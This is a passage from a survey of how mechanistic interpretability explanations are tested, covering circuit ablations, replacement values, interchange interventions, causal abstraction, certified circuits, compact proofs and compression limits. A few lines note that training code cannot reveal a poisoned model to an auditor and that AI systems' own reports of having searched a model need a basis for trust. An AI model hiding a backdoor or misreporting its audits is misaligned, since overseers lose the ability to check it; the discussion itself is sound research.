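| Test | What a successful result can miss |
|---|---|
| Keep only the circuit, and the behaviour survives | The search may have built a circuit that the whole network doesn't use |
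| Remove the circuit, and the behaviour disappears | The network may need the circuit for every task, or the description of what it does may be wrong |
| Swap an internal value between two inputs, and the output changes as predicted | The swap may act through a route that normally stays idle |
| Predict what the network does on new kinds of input | A different mechanism may lead to the same predictions |
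| Prove a limit on the network's errors | The proof covers one property on one set of inputs, and complete proofs exist only for tiny networks |

### Keeping the circuit and removing it

The first two tests measure sufficiency and necessity. Both need controls, because a search can find an accurate circuit even for a nonsense task. *MechRL* (2026), which uses AI agents to find circuits, compares them with random circuits that have the same number of connections. If a random circuit scores nearly as well, the particular connections don't matter much.

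The result also depends on what the test leaves connected. Suppose an account includes a connection from one attention head to another. A strict test keeps only that connection, but according to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), most studies keep everything the first head sends out. The head may then affect the output through connections that aren't in the account. Averages can also hide failures. A circuit that is right on 90% of prompts might fail on every prompt that mentions names in an unusual order. The same paper cites earlier work in which many published circuits failed strict tests of sufficiency and necessity.

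### What to put in place of a removed part

A test that replaces a part's value can give different results depending on whether the replacement is zero, an average or the part's value on another input. Suppose a model chooses between "Mary" and "John" by adding the values of three parts and answering "Mary" if the total is above 10. Parts A and B do the same thing: each is 5 when the answer should be "Mary" and 1 when it should be "John", so each averages 3 if the two answers are equally common. Part C is always 6. The total is therefore 16 on a "Mary" prompt and 8 on a "John" prompt.

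This is what happens on a "Mary" prompt:

| Part removed | Set to zero | Set to its average | Taken from a "John" prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 11, Mary | 14, Mary | 12, Mary |
| B alone | 11, Mary | 14, Mary | 12, Mary |
| A and B | 6, John | 12, Mary | 8, John |
| C alone | 10, John | 16, Mary | 16, Mary |

A researcher who removed one part at a time would conclude that A and B are both useless. Removing both together changes the answer, unless the researcher replaces their values with averages, which leave the total above 10. Setting C to zero makes it look responsible for the choice, although C has the same value on every prompt and so can't distinguish the names. Substituting values from a "John" prompt gives the correct result here, but substituting values from another "Mary" prompt would change nothing.

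It helps to run the test in the other direction, which Barez and colleagues describe as starting from an input that lacks the relevant information and copying in a part's value from an input that has it. Copying A's value of 5 into a "John" prompt raises the total from 8 to 12, and the model answers "Mary". So A is enough to produce the answer, even though the model can also produce it without A.

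The replacement also affects which of two circuits looks better. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, took circuits that earlier researchers had identified and exchanged some of their components for others, which gave them many circuits of equal size. They scored each circuit by how closely its predictions matched the full model's, measured by KL divergence, with everything outside the circuit replaced. Then they checked how well it reproduced the model's behaviour on new prompts, always using replacement values from other prompts. The table gives the share of pairs in which the worse circuit on the second measure got the better score on the first:

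| Task | Values from other prompts | Averages | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the indirect object | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Complete a later year | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| Complete Python documentation | 5.6% | 12.7% | 18.6% |
| Complete an acronym | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% |

On the year task, the score with zeros was wrong more often than right. The comparison favours the first column, since the second measure also uses values from other prompts. Most of the errors in the first column were small, with a median loss of one percentage point, compared with 14 points with zeros.

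Geng and colleagues explain the wrong rankings by arguing that replacing everything outside a circuit gives the parts inside it unusual inputs. One circuit may perform better than another on these inputs without being closer to what the model normally does. To test this, they chose 100 clear cases of wrong ranking and restored some of the model's real signals outside the circuits. In 96 cases they found a set of signals that corrected the ranking, both on the prompts used in the search and on new ones. Because they tried up to 50 sets per case, this is good evidence that the signals outside a circuit affect its ranking, but it doesn't establish which signals should be restored.

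### Swapping values between inputs

Removing a part can show that the network needs it, but a swap can test what the part does. Suppose a network is given two pairs of objects and must output "yes" if both pairs match or neither does, and "no" if only one does. One possible account is that the network first computes whether each pair matches, then compares the two results.

Suppose a researcher gives the network the objects A, A, B, C. The first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the answer is "no". The researcher then runs the network on D, E, F, F, where the first pair doesn't match, and copies the activations that supposedly store this fact into the first run. If the account is right, the network now answers "yes", as if neither pair matched. Researchers call this swap an interchange intervention. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that produce the predicted answer.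 Guessing would give about 50% on a task like this.

Causal abstraction is the general theory behind the test. It requires a translation from the network's activations to the variables of a simpler algorithm, such that

translation of (network after a swap) = algorithm after the matching swap

for every swap in some agreed set. The algorithm must therefore get the intermediate steps right as well as the final answers.

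A variable in the simple account often doesn't correspond to a single neuron. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns a rotation of the activation vector, swaps some of the rotated coordinates, and rotates the vector back. It can find a variable spread over many neurons, provided the variable occupies its own directions.

If only the match within the first pair matters, replacing the stored value with one from any other input whose first pair matches should not change the answer. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) lists causal scrubbing, a method from 2022, as a test that uses such behaviour-preserving replacements.

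### The trouble with flexible translations

DAS allows only rotations and similar linear maps, but causal abstraction itself has no such restriction. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that without that restriction, almost any algorithm for a task passes the interchange test on any network that does the task.

Sutter and colleagues' theorem has five assumptions, which they argue are reasonable in practice but which can fail. The possible inputs must be countable, as texts are. Each layer must preserve enough information to tell all inputs apart, and some setting of each layer's activations must be able to produce each output. The network must have room for the algorithm's steps in the right order, and it must perform the task correctly.

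Intuitively, an unrestricted translation can perform the algorithm's computation itself. If the activations identify the input, the translation can look up the algorithm's output after a swap, then choose activations that make the later layers produce that output. The test then succeeds even if the network never computed the algorithm's intermediate variables.

This also happens in practice. On the matching-pairs task, linear translations were much less accurate in the network's third layer than in earlier ones, which suggests that the intermediate results are easiest to find in the early layers. But more flexible translations were almost perfectly accurate in every layer. Sutter and colleagues then tested an algorithm for identifying the indirect object on Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million weights. Flexible translations reached 100% accuracy even in models with random weights,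 which can't do the task.

One reply is to keep translations linear. In the largest Pythia model, the accuracy of linear translations rose during training roughly in step with the model's own ability, and came close to 100% only at the end. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), a philosophical defence of the theory, adds that nobody had found a pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable non-linearly. But researchers mostly look with linear tools, which weakens this support. Small networks trained on artificial tasks can store information non-linearly. Even linear translations sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they may also learn part of the task.

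I find the other reply more convincing, which is to test whether the translation works on material it hasn't seen. When Sutter and colleagues trained a translation on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with other names, its accuracy was low. The theorem guarantees that a perfect translation exists, but not that anyone can use limited data to learn one that also works on other data. A researcher can also run the same search on a network with random weights. If it succeeds there too, the original result is little evidence of what the trained network does.

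### Several explanations of one network

More than one account can pass even strict criteria. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are many equivalent ways to compute XOR. A network could check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or it could check separately whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is.

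The network was small enough for the researchers to try every possible circuit, and they found 85 that gave perfect answers on their own. On average, each circuit's units could be consistently read as logic gates in about 536 ways, for a total of 45,543 interpretations. The researchers also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places where the network might carry them out. Both algorithms passed every interchange test, at a total of 159 sets of locations, so the tests couldn't show which one the network "really" used.

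XOR is an unusually lenient test because it has only four input combinations, apart from some added noise. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of valid explanations, up to about four gates. But larger networks had more, with the median number of interpreted circuits rising from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five. No network had exactly one. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone had 3,209 valid circuits.

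These counts include circuits that differ by a single connection, and differences that small may not matter to anyone. Whether larger differences matter depends on the purpose. An engineer who only wants to predict or control the output can use any account that does so reliably. A researcher who claims that the network checks for "at least one" before it checks for "both" needs evidence that rules out the other recipes. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) points out that matching a model's outputs is necessary but not sufficient for matching its algorithm.

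*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* asks an easier question: do two models work the same way, whatever that way is? It treats two interpretations as equivalent if every network that carries out one also carries out the other. To estimate this, the researchers change parts of each model that lie outside its circuit, which gives variants that should still use the same algorithm. They then check whether a model's activations resemble those of its own variant more than those of the other model, allowing for linear transformations. Each round makes this comparison once from each side. If *s* is the number of times a model's own variant is at least as close, after *n* rounds the score is

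congruity = 1 − |*s*/*n* − 1|

If the two models work the same way, each comparison is equally likely to go either way, so *s* is about *n* and the score is near 1. If they work differently, a model's own variant is always closer, so *s* is 2*n* and the score is 0.

To test the method on cases with known answers, the researchers wrote six programs that check whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. Four sort the numbers first and two rely on counting. They made 100 transformers from each program, and the method told the six programs apart. Pairs of different sorting programs had an average score of 0.43, compared with 0.01 for pairs of one sorting and one counting program. On identifying indirect objects, pairs of one GPT-2 and one Pythia model had an average score of 0.13, while the averages within the two families were 0.73 and 0.92. This agrees with earlier studies that found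 different circuits in the two families.

If this holds up, researchers could study a small model and apply the result to a large one. However, they need to know the circuit before making the variants, so a wrong circuit could give a misleading score. A high score also doesn't establish which description of the shared algorithm is correct.

### Would other examples give the same circuit?

A circuit search starts from a set of examples, and replacing a few of them with equally good ones can change the result. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, introduced a way to keep only the parts that don't depend on the exact examples. They drop each example at random with probability *p*, run the search on the rest, and repeat this 1,000 times. A part stays in the circuit if the search would include it with a probability above a threshold τ. The decision then provably remains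 the same, with 99.9% confidence, after up to *r* additions, removals or replacements of examples, where

*r* = log(1.5 − τ) / log *p*, rounded down

For images, they usually set *p* to 0.6 and τ to 0.95. This gives log 0.55 / log 0.6, or about 1.17, so the guarantee covers a single change (*r* = 1). Dropping 99% of the examples each time would raise *r* to 59, but the search would then need a much larger set.

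The certified circuits were smaller. In GPT-2, the certified circuits for identifying indirect objects kept 12.9% of the connections, compared with 30% for those found by the ordinary search, and both were 100% accurate. In an image classifier, certified circuits found using ordinary photographs were 94% accurate on a set of very difficult ones, compared with 60% for uncertified circuits and 7% for the full model.

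A circuit that is right on 94% of pictures when the model is right on 7% isn't reproducing the model's behaviour. The researchers also tested each circuit only on pictures of its own class, so a crocodile circuit that labelled every picture "crocodile" would score 100%. Stability is still worth checking, because an account that changes when a few examples change can't be a reliable description of the model, but a search with a consistent bias would give the same wrong answer each time.

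*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) instead shows how to guarantee that a fixed circuit agrees with the model throughout a continuous region of inputs, such as all small changes to an image. Anani and colleagues note that this requires exact verification software, which limits it to small models and datasets.

Even with either guarantee, researchers still need to test a prediction about a new kind of input. The prediction should be one that could easily turn out wrong, like the one about stray brackets from the bracket-counting circuit.

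### Comparing methods on a benchmark

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) introduced a Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark that covers four tasks and five models. One track tests how well methods find the circuit, meaning the components and connections that matter for a task. Each method is used to produce circuits of several sizes, and its score is the area under the curve of faithfulness against size, which favours methods whose circuits are faithful even when small. The other track tests how well methods find where a model stores a particular variable, and the score depends on whether changing the variable there has the expected effect.

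The best methods for finding circuits estimated each part's influence or trained a mask that switches parts on and off. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses labelled examples, was best at finding variables. Sparse autoencoder features did no better than raw neurons, which is consistent with later work where neurons performed well.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports on a competition based on the benchmark. Combining several methods and filtering out parts with unstable effects improved the circuits. Non-linear methods brought large gains on the variable track, but Sutter and colleagues' results make those gains hard to interpret, because a more flexible method can score higher by doing more of the computation itself. The circuit scores could also be affected by the ranking errors that Geng and colleagues found. The benchmark can help researchers choose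 a method, but a method's high score doesn't establish that a particular circuit is right.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposed a stricter test. Someone who understands a network should be able to prove that it is accurate without running it on every input. The better the understanding, the shorter the proof should be for the same guarantee.

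"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" studies 151 one-layer transformers trained to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The models all work in much the same way. One attention head gives about 3.4 times as much attention to a number as to the next smaller one, and copies what it attends to. There are only 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, so a computer can check them all to find the true accuracy.

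The shorter proofs use the explanation to avoid checking most of these inputs. Because the head takes a weighted average, a model that is right on certain simple sequences must also be right on mixtures of them. The proofs therefore only need to check sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last, and one other. Even shorter proofs group many small numbers together and assume the worst about anything the explanation leaves out, much like the adversary in VPD.

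| Proof | Calculations needed | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also treat small numbers together | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding up worst cases | 2 million | 34.9% |

The methods in the last two rows differ only in how they combine the parts. Suppose one part contributes 0 and the other 10 on some inputs, and the reverse on the rest. Their sum is always 10, but adding each part's lowest value gives 0. Tracking how the parts vary together avoids this underestimate.

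Small errors are the main obstacle. When the researchers approximated several matrices separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst possible way, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. There may be no short explanation of why such errors mostly cancel in practice, and the problem gets worse with more layers.

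Proofs can also separate rival explanations. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) studies networks that learn to combine two rearrangements of five objects. One earlier group had argued that these networks represent rearrangements as matrices and multiply them. Another had argued that the neurons divide the rearrangements into blocks and respond the same way to every rearrangement in a block. Wu and colleagues found a more detailed structure that accounts for both groups' observations.

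To test an explanation, researchers build an idealised network that follows it exactly, then calculate the most that the real network could differ from it. If the right answer leads by 5 in the idealised network and the difference can reduce that lead by at most 3, the real network must also be right. If the difference could reduce the lead by 6, the test can't establish whether the real network is right.

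The block explanation never guaranteed more than 0% accuracy for any of the 100 trained networks. The new explanation guaranteed at least 95% for 45 of them, and the proofs took about a third as long as checking every input. It guaranteed nothing for roughly half the networks. When the researchers inspected these, they found that many lacked the proposed structure. Without the failed proofs, they might have missed these gaps.

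Wu and colleagues also repeated the interventions that earlier researchers had used to support the block explanation, but on a network where that explanation couldn't be true. The results again seemed to support it, so an intervention that goes as predicted can be weak evidence for an account. Failing to prove an account is also weak evidence against it, because the account may be right and the proof's worst-case assumptions too pessimistic.

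Earlier accounts of networks that add numbers on a clock face left the MLP unexplained. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) extended the method to cover it. Writing each proof by hand is still slow, so *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines how to build one from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that uses a single set of features for many layers. The researchers tried this on a story-writing model with 33 million weights and got meaningful bounds for individual MLP layers, but not for the whole model, because too many features act on each neuron at once. Nobody can yet use this approach to certify an explanation of a large language model.

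### A procedure for a reviewer

No single score is enough. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, evaluates each circuit in six ways for this reason. A reviewer who has to decide whether to trust an account could do the following:

1. **Get the claim in writing.** It should name the model, the behaviour, the range of inputs, and everything the account leaves out, such as attention patterns or error terms.
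2. **Run the circuit alone.** Keep only the connections in the account, and look at the results for each type of prompt as well as the average. Compare them with random circuits of the same size, and run the same search on a nonsense task.
3. **Remove the circuit from the full model.** Remove its parts one at a time, then in groups, so that backups don't hide their importance.
4. **Change the replacement values.** Use averages and values from several other inputs, including inputs with a different right answer. If the verdict changes, find out why before relying on it.
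5. **Swap internal values.** Write down the exact answer the account predicts for each swap. If the test uses a learned translation, keep it simple, try it on names or topics it hasn't seen, and repeat the search on a model with random weights.
6. **Repeat the search with other examples.** Be wary of any part that appears only some of the time.
7. **Try to write a rival account.** Look for an input or an intervention on which the two accounts disagree, and test the model on it.
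8. **Predict a failure.** Use the account to find inputs on which the model should make a particular mistake, then run the original model, not a simplified copy.
9. **Ask for a proof if the network is small enough.** Otherwise, limit approval to the kinds of input and intervention that someone has tested.

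## How far a network can be simplified

Tests can reject a bad explanation of a network, but they can't show whether a good short one exists. Most functions have no short description, and even when one exists, finding it may take too long.

### Description length

Description length is the number of bits it takes to state something in full. A table of all the sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 has 10,000 entries, each with 199 possible values (0 to 198). Each entry takes log₂ 199, or about 7.6 bits, so the whole table takes about 76,000 bits. The instruction "add the two numbers" gives the same answers and takes about 150 bits, at 8 bits per character.

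We can show by counting that most tables of this size have no such shortcut. Let *N* be the number of bits in the full table, so that there are about 2ᴺ possible tables. A description is a string of zeros and ones, and fewer than 2ᴺ⁻¹⁰ strings are at least 11 bits shorter than the full table. Each string can describe only one table, so fewer than one table in 1,000 has a description that saves even 11 of the 76,000 bits.

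Many functions fall between these extremes. Suppose someone replaces 100 of the sums with random numbers. A full description then consists of the rule and a list of exceptions. Each exception takes about 13.3 bits for its position and 7.6 for its value, so the total is about 2,250 bits. Leaving out the exceptions shortens the description to 150 bits but makes it wrong on about 1% of the entries.

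The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (Suzuki and Wang, 2026) gives the example of "01" repeated a million times, which a one-line program can produce. No procedure can calculate this complexity for every object, and failing to find a short program does little to prove that none exists.

*The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) applies this measure to models. A perfect explanation must be at least as long as the shortest program that computes the same function, so any shorter explanation must be wrong for at least one input. This is true almost by definition, but it shows that the number of weights doesn't set the minimum length. A network with two million weights that adds correctly still has a 150-bit explanation of its answers. An explanation of how it reaches them would be longer, because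 it would also have to describe the steps.

### The argument that trained weights can't be compressed far

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, argue that researchers should study how networks learn instead of trying to read the result. Their argument has five steps:

1. People can understand the code that defines and trains a network, which fills a few pages.
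2. So far, people have needed a compact description to understand a system in this way.
3. Some skills have no known compact description. Three rules are enough to be unbeatable at tic-tac-toe, even though there are 255,168 possible games. Go seems to need a huge number of rules, and any short list leaves out many that matter.
4. A network gets most of its information from the world, which is full of arbitrary detail. Adults know that balloons are rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that a famous song has red ones. No general principle implies these facts.
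5. In complex domains, compressed versions of a system tend to perform poorly.

They conclude that people probably can't compress a network trained on a rich task into a form they could understand. They recommend studying its architecture, objective and learning rule instead, and recommend that neuroscientists study brains the same way. But they accept that someone might find an intermediate language for describing trained networks. A useful one would let programmers build a capable network without training it. Astra's Breakout network met that standard, but Astra's digit classifier, which was right only half the time, did not.

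Training code is easier to understand than trained weights, but the same code can produce a normal model or a poisoned one, depending on the data. An auditor therefore can't tell from the code which one a company is about to release. The code is more useful to an engineer who wants to train a better model.

A description of a network needs to be compact partly because human memory is limited, but people can work with descriptions too long to remember. No programmer remembers every line of a large operating system, yet programmers can find and repair faults in it because others divided it into named pieces with known connections. A long description of a network could be useful if it were divided in the same way.

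The claim that rich skills require a lot of information has better support. In *Requential Coding*, Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026) measured how far language models can be compressed. Their method trains a student model to imitate a teacher. At each step, the student generates possible batches of training data, using random numbers that anyone can reproduce. The teacher picks one, and the student trains on it. Someone who knows the student's starting point and training procedure needs only the list of picks to rebuild the student. Recording each pick takes roughly as many bits as the KL divergence between the two models, so it takes very few when they make nearly the same predictions.

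For models trained with the usual balance between size and amount of text, the list came to about 1 bit per weight, compared with the 16 or 32 bits normally used to store each weight. Larger models also needed fewer bits than smaller ones to reach the same loss, so the number of weights is a poor guide to how much a network has learned.

Even at 1 bit per weight, a model with a billion weights takes about 125 megabytes, roughly the size of the text of 200 novels. The true minimum could be lower, partly because the list of training batches never gets shorter when the student forgets something. But it would have to be far lower before a person could read it. The list is also useless as an explanation, since it records only which batches to train on. This fits Lillicrap and Kording's view that the recipe for a network is simpler than the network it produces.

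The claim about the world needs a qualification, because a network doesn't store everything in its data. Qiu and colleagues trained models on several kinds of data and compared the lengths of the lists. Uniformly random strings contain a lot of information, but they gave very short lists because there was nothing to learn. Images gave longer lists, and text gave the longest. The length of the list therefore depends on how much structure a model can learn, not on how unpredictable the data are. The facts about balloons still make a short description difficult, because a model can learn them.

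### Simple rules in weights that resist compression

Lillicrap and Kording cite image classifiers that nobody could readily compress below about 100,000 adjustable numbers. But one kind of compression can fail even when a short description exists. In *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank*, Xu (2026) trained 15 small transformers, each of which learned three tasks at once, finding the remainder when *x* + *y*, *x* × *y* and *x*² + *y*² are divided by 97. The transformers had between 315,000 and 2.2 million weights, and all were at least 97% accurate on average.

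Xu then tried to rebuild each network from a simplified version of the change in its weights during training. One method kept the 64 largest rank-one pieces of each matrix. Another looked for patterns shared by several matrices. A third treated each copy of the network saved during training as one long list of weights and found the main directions in which the list had moved.

| What Xu kept | Accuracy of the rebuilt networks |
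|---|---|
| The 64 largest pieces of each matrix | 3–87% |
| Half of the patterns shared across matrices | 1–11% |
| Five directions from the training run | 93–99% |

A piece's size was a poor guide to its importance. In some networks, 50 pieces per matrix captured about 88% of the weight change, measured by its squared size, but gave accuracy close to guessing. The algorithm depended on the combined effect of many small pieces in different matrices.

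Each of the five directions contains a number for every weight it covers, so writing out all five takes about five times as many numbers as writing out the weights themselves. The directions' short description is again a recipe for training, because repeating the training run would reproduce them.

Xu's results still weaken the inference that a network has no short explanation if its weights can't be compressed. All three tasks have one-line rules, and researchers had already worked out how similar networks add numbers on a clock face. The tasks were also separable, since removing ten directions associated with addition lowered accuracy on addition by 10 to 35 percentage points but left the other two tasks within about 1% of their original accuracy. Xu describes this as separation in activation space, although the test removes directions from the combined list of weights. Parts that span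 many matrices may therefore be easier to interpret than pieces of a single matrix. VPD splits each matrix separately, but it selects pieces by their effect on the output rather than their size, and Xu didn't test that way of selecting them.

### The price of a complete explanation

Suzuki and Wang prove a limit that applies to any kind of explanation. A complete explanation, as they define it, lets someone calculate the probability that the model gives to every possible answer. Leaving out a constant and a small logarithmic term, their result for a single prompt is

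−log₂(probability of the right answer) + length of the explanation ≥ complexity of the right answer

An answer's complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces it from the prompt. Someone with a complete explanation of the model can use the model's probabilities to encode the answer. An answer with a probability of 1/8, for example, needs a code of about 3 bits. The explanation and the code together describe the answer, so their combined length can't be less than the answer's complexity. If the answer has a complexity of 1,000 bits and the model gives it a probability of 2⁻²⁰⁰, the code takes about 200 bits and the explanation needs at least roughly 800.

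Suzuki and Wang conclude that a model that performs well in a complex environment can't have an explanation that is both short and completely faithful. They advise researchers to explain only the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for its use.

The limit is weaker than this conclusion suggests. An answer's complexity can't be much greater than its length, so the theorem never requires an explanation much longer than the answer. It doesn't rule out a one-page explanation of a one-page answer, or a perfect manual of a few hundred pages for the whole model. The theorem also doesn't cover explanations with a small, known error, which Suzuki and Wang leave to future work.

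### Explaining less than everything

Researchers can avoid much of the problem by explaining a single behaviour. A model may store millions of facts but use none of them to close a string with the right quotation mark. OpenAI's weight-sparse model needs only nine connections for this task. Explaining a single behaviour works best when the behaviour follows a rule. An explanation of everything a model might write about balloons would have to include the facts it stores about them.

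It also helps to allow some error and state its size, though the errors are still large for real language models. A model reduced to the pieces that VPD identified as important performed about as well as one trained with a tenth of the original model's pretraining compute.

Whether an error is acceptable depends on where it occurs. Someone who wants to know how the table with 100 altered sums works can ignore the exceptions. If an attacker chose those 100 entries to steal money from a payroll system, a description that leaves them out is useless to an auditor, even though it is right 99% of the time.

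Another approach is to describe the kinds of parts a network has and treat their contents as data. Suppose a model stores a million facts, each worth 40 bits, and retrieves them all in the same way. The facts take 40 million bits, but a page might be enough to explain how the model retrieves them. Some evidence suggests that the same kinds of parts recur across models. In a talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah mentions that his team found curve detectors in every vision model they examined. Knowing the kinds of parts can show researchers where to look in a model, but it doesn't tell them what the model will answer.

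### Explanation as compression

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, turn these choices into a formal theory. They start from

total description length = length of the explanation + length of the corrections

where the corrections are whatever someone would need to add to recover the model's behaviour. Researchers can inspect the model fully, so they don't have to trade one term against the other. They can set the largest error they will accept, then look for the shortest explanation that meets the limit.

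The error limit applies to each part as well as to the final output. Otherwise, a label such as "a mathematical function" could count as an explanation of any part. Researchers can measure the error only on inputs that matter to them, or include interventions if they want the explanation to predict the effects of changing the model.

A shorter description can be harder to understand. Gauderis and colleagues therefore count both the bits needed to describe the parts and their connections and the bits needed to relate the parts to ideas people already have. Suppose one description takes 1,000 bits to describe the parts and 200 to interpret them, and a more compact one takes 700 and 600. The total rises from 1,200 to 1,300 bits, so the compact description is a worse explanation. Their parsimony criterion accepts a simplification only if it removes at least as many bits from the description as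 it adds to the interpretation. The list of training batches from requential coding would do badly on this criterion because it is short but nearly impossible to interpret.

Splitting a network into smaller parts involves a similar trade-off, because each part is simpler but there are more connections to describe. Gauderis and colleagues cite a theorem that any function a computer can calculate efficiently can be built from parts that each depend on only a few variables. The number of parts grows no faster than a power of the problem's size, but there can still be far too many for a person to follow.

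The theory can't establish that people will understand the parts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract. Gauderis and colleagues treat a related idea, that people can understand most of the important behaviour of such systems, as a conjecture. Their formal results don't depend on it, but the practical value of searching for short descriptions does. The effort interpretation takes also depends on the reader, and researchers have made much less progress on measuring or reducing it.

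### Why the smallest circuit is hard to find

In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied how long it takes to find circuits in MLPs and showed that many circuit-finding problems are NP-hard. A fast method that solved every case of one of these problems would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems for which no one has found one. A method counts as fast if its running time grows no faster than some power of the problem's size.

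| Task | For one input | For every possible input |
|---|---|---|
| Find a circuit below a given size that gives the network's answer | Hard to find, easy to check | Hard to find and to check |
| Find a small set of neurons whose removal changes the answer | Hard | Hard |
| Find a circuit that works, plus one neuron it can't do without | Easy | Unknown |

It takes a single run to check a circuit on one input, but checking it on every possible input is much harder because one failure is enough to reject it. Adolfi and colleagues think this partly explains why circuits that look faithful in tests can fail on other kinds of input.

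Adolfi and colleagues show that, under standard assumptions, no fast method can guarantee finding even a nearly minimal circuit, meaning one within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest. The difficulty remains in networks with few layers.

A simple search can solve the easy task in the last row. It removes neurons one at a time until the network's answer changes, then puts the last one back. The resulting circuit works, and it needs that last neuron. For a network of 1,000 neurons, this takes at most 1,000 runs, but the search might stop at 600 neurons when a different set of 10 would have worked.

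Some widely used search methods remove one component at a time, so their results can contain many unnecessary parts. Even some of the condensed circuits contained a smaller circuit that worked. Ordinary tests can support the claim that a small circuit works on certain inputs, but showing that it is the smallest possible circuit, or that it works on every input, requires much more than ordinary tests.

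These results describe the worst case, and particular networks may be easier. Researchers can translate the single-input circuit problems into another NP-hard problem, deciding whether a logical formula can be true, which existing software can often solve even for large formulas. They can also narrow the search, for example to 20 suspected backup neurons. Testing every combination of those takes about a million runs, which is practical for a small network, but 60 neurons would take about 10¹⁸. Adolfi and colleagues doubt that trained networks generally have a structure that makes the search easy. Weight-sparse training may help by leaving fewer connections to search.

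### The dispute over full reverse engineering

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue against making full reverse engineering a priority in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They doubt that anyone could reduce the behaviour of an advanced model, whose weights fill terabytes, to a paragraph. If that were possible, they say, engineers could probably have built a much smaller model. They add that compression loses rare cases, where many safety problems occur.

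They also point to earlier findings that weakened or disappeared when the task or data changed. One team spent months studying Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, and found a group of neurons involved in a particular task, but those neurons accounted for less of the model's behavior when the task's format changed slightly. Another group found a clear pattern in what activated a neuron in the language model BERT, but the pattern disappeared on a different dataset.

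The argument about length is a strong reason to doubt that a complete explanation could fit in a paragraph, but researchers could aim for something closer to a large technical manual. The argument about rare cases is harder to answer, because a manual that left them out could miss the behaviour an auditor most needs to know about.

Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to study patterns of activity across many neurons, much as meteorologists study weather without following every molecule. Lillicrap and Kording had already questioned a similar comparison between brains and gases. Temperature and pressure describe a gas well because its atoms are interchangeable and quickly lose any trace of their past, whereas each brain cell may be unique and carry traces of a lifetime's experience. The same objection applies to a network whose weights store different facts. High-level patterns may be enough to detect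 or change a general tendency, such as dishonesty, but they are unlikely to capture everything the network has learned.

Leo Gao, first author of the weight-sparse transformer work, argues the opposite in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compares full understanding to using a debugger, which can reveal several false assumptions at once, and testing a model from outside to adding print statements one at a time. He also thinks an alignment method is more likely to keep working on future models if researchers understand why it works.

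Gao thinks progress has been substantial. The 2022 circuit for identifying indirect objects in GPT-2 consists of whole attention heads, each with 64 channels, while his team's circuits explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. He acknowledges that the comparison favours the newer work because his team trained new models to be readable. He also says that every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest tests of understanding he can think of. He takes this as a sign of room for measurable progress, but it also shows how far researchers are from their goal. As a next step, he proposes building a fully interpretable model at the level of GPT-1, a 2018 language model, which could reveal recurring structures that help with larger models.

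In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team says it has stopped pursuing complete reverse engineering, which still seems "far out of reach", though it doesn't rule it out. The team regrets spending much of 2024 improving how accurately and sparsely SAEs reconstructed activations, because those scores didn't show whether SAEs were useful. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) explains that the team now judges its work by measurable tasks connected to safety goals.

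Interpretability research has produced some useful results, despite claims that it has produced none. Stanford's *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* lists several, including a leading image classifier in 2013 and better designs for some language models. But all of these came from partial understanding, so they are better evidence for DeepMind's approach than for Gao's.

A commenter on Gao's essay argues that nobody could hold all the detail of an advanced model in mind. Gao's supporters might reply that a person only needs to look up the parts relevant to their question. The commenter answers that, to be certain, the person would also have to show that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model changes the result. Backup parts make this harder to show in practice. Another commenter suggests that AI systems could do much of the work. They could search far more of a model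 than people can, but someone would still need a reason to trust their report that nothing else matters.

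## Acting on the explanation

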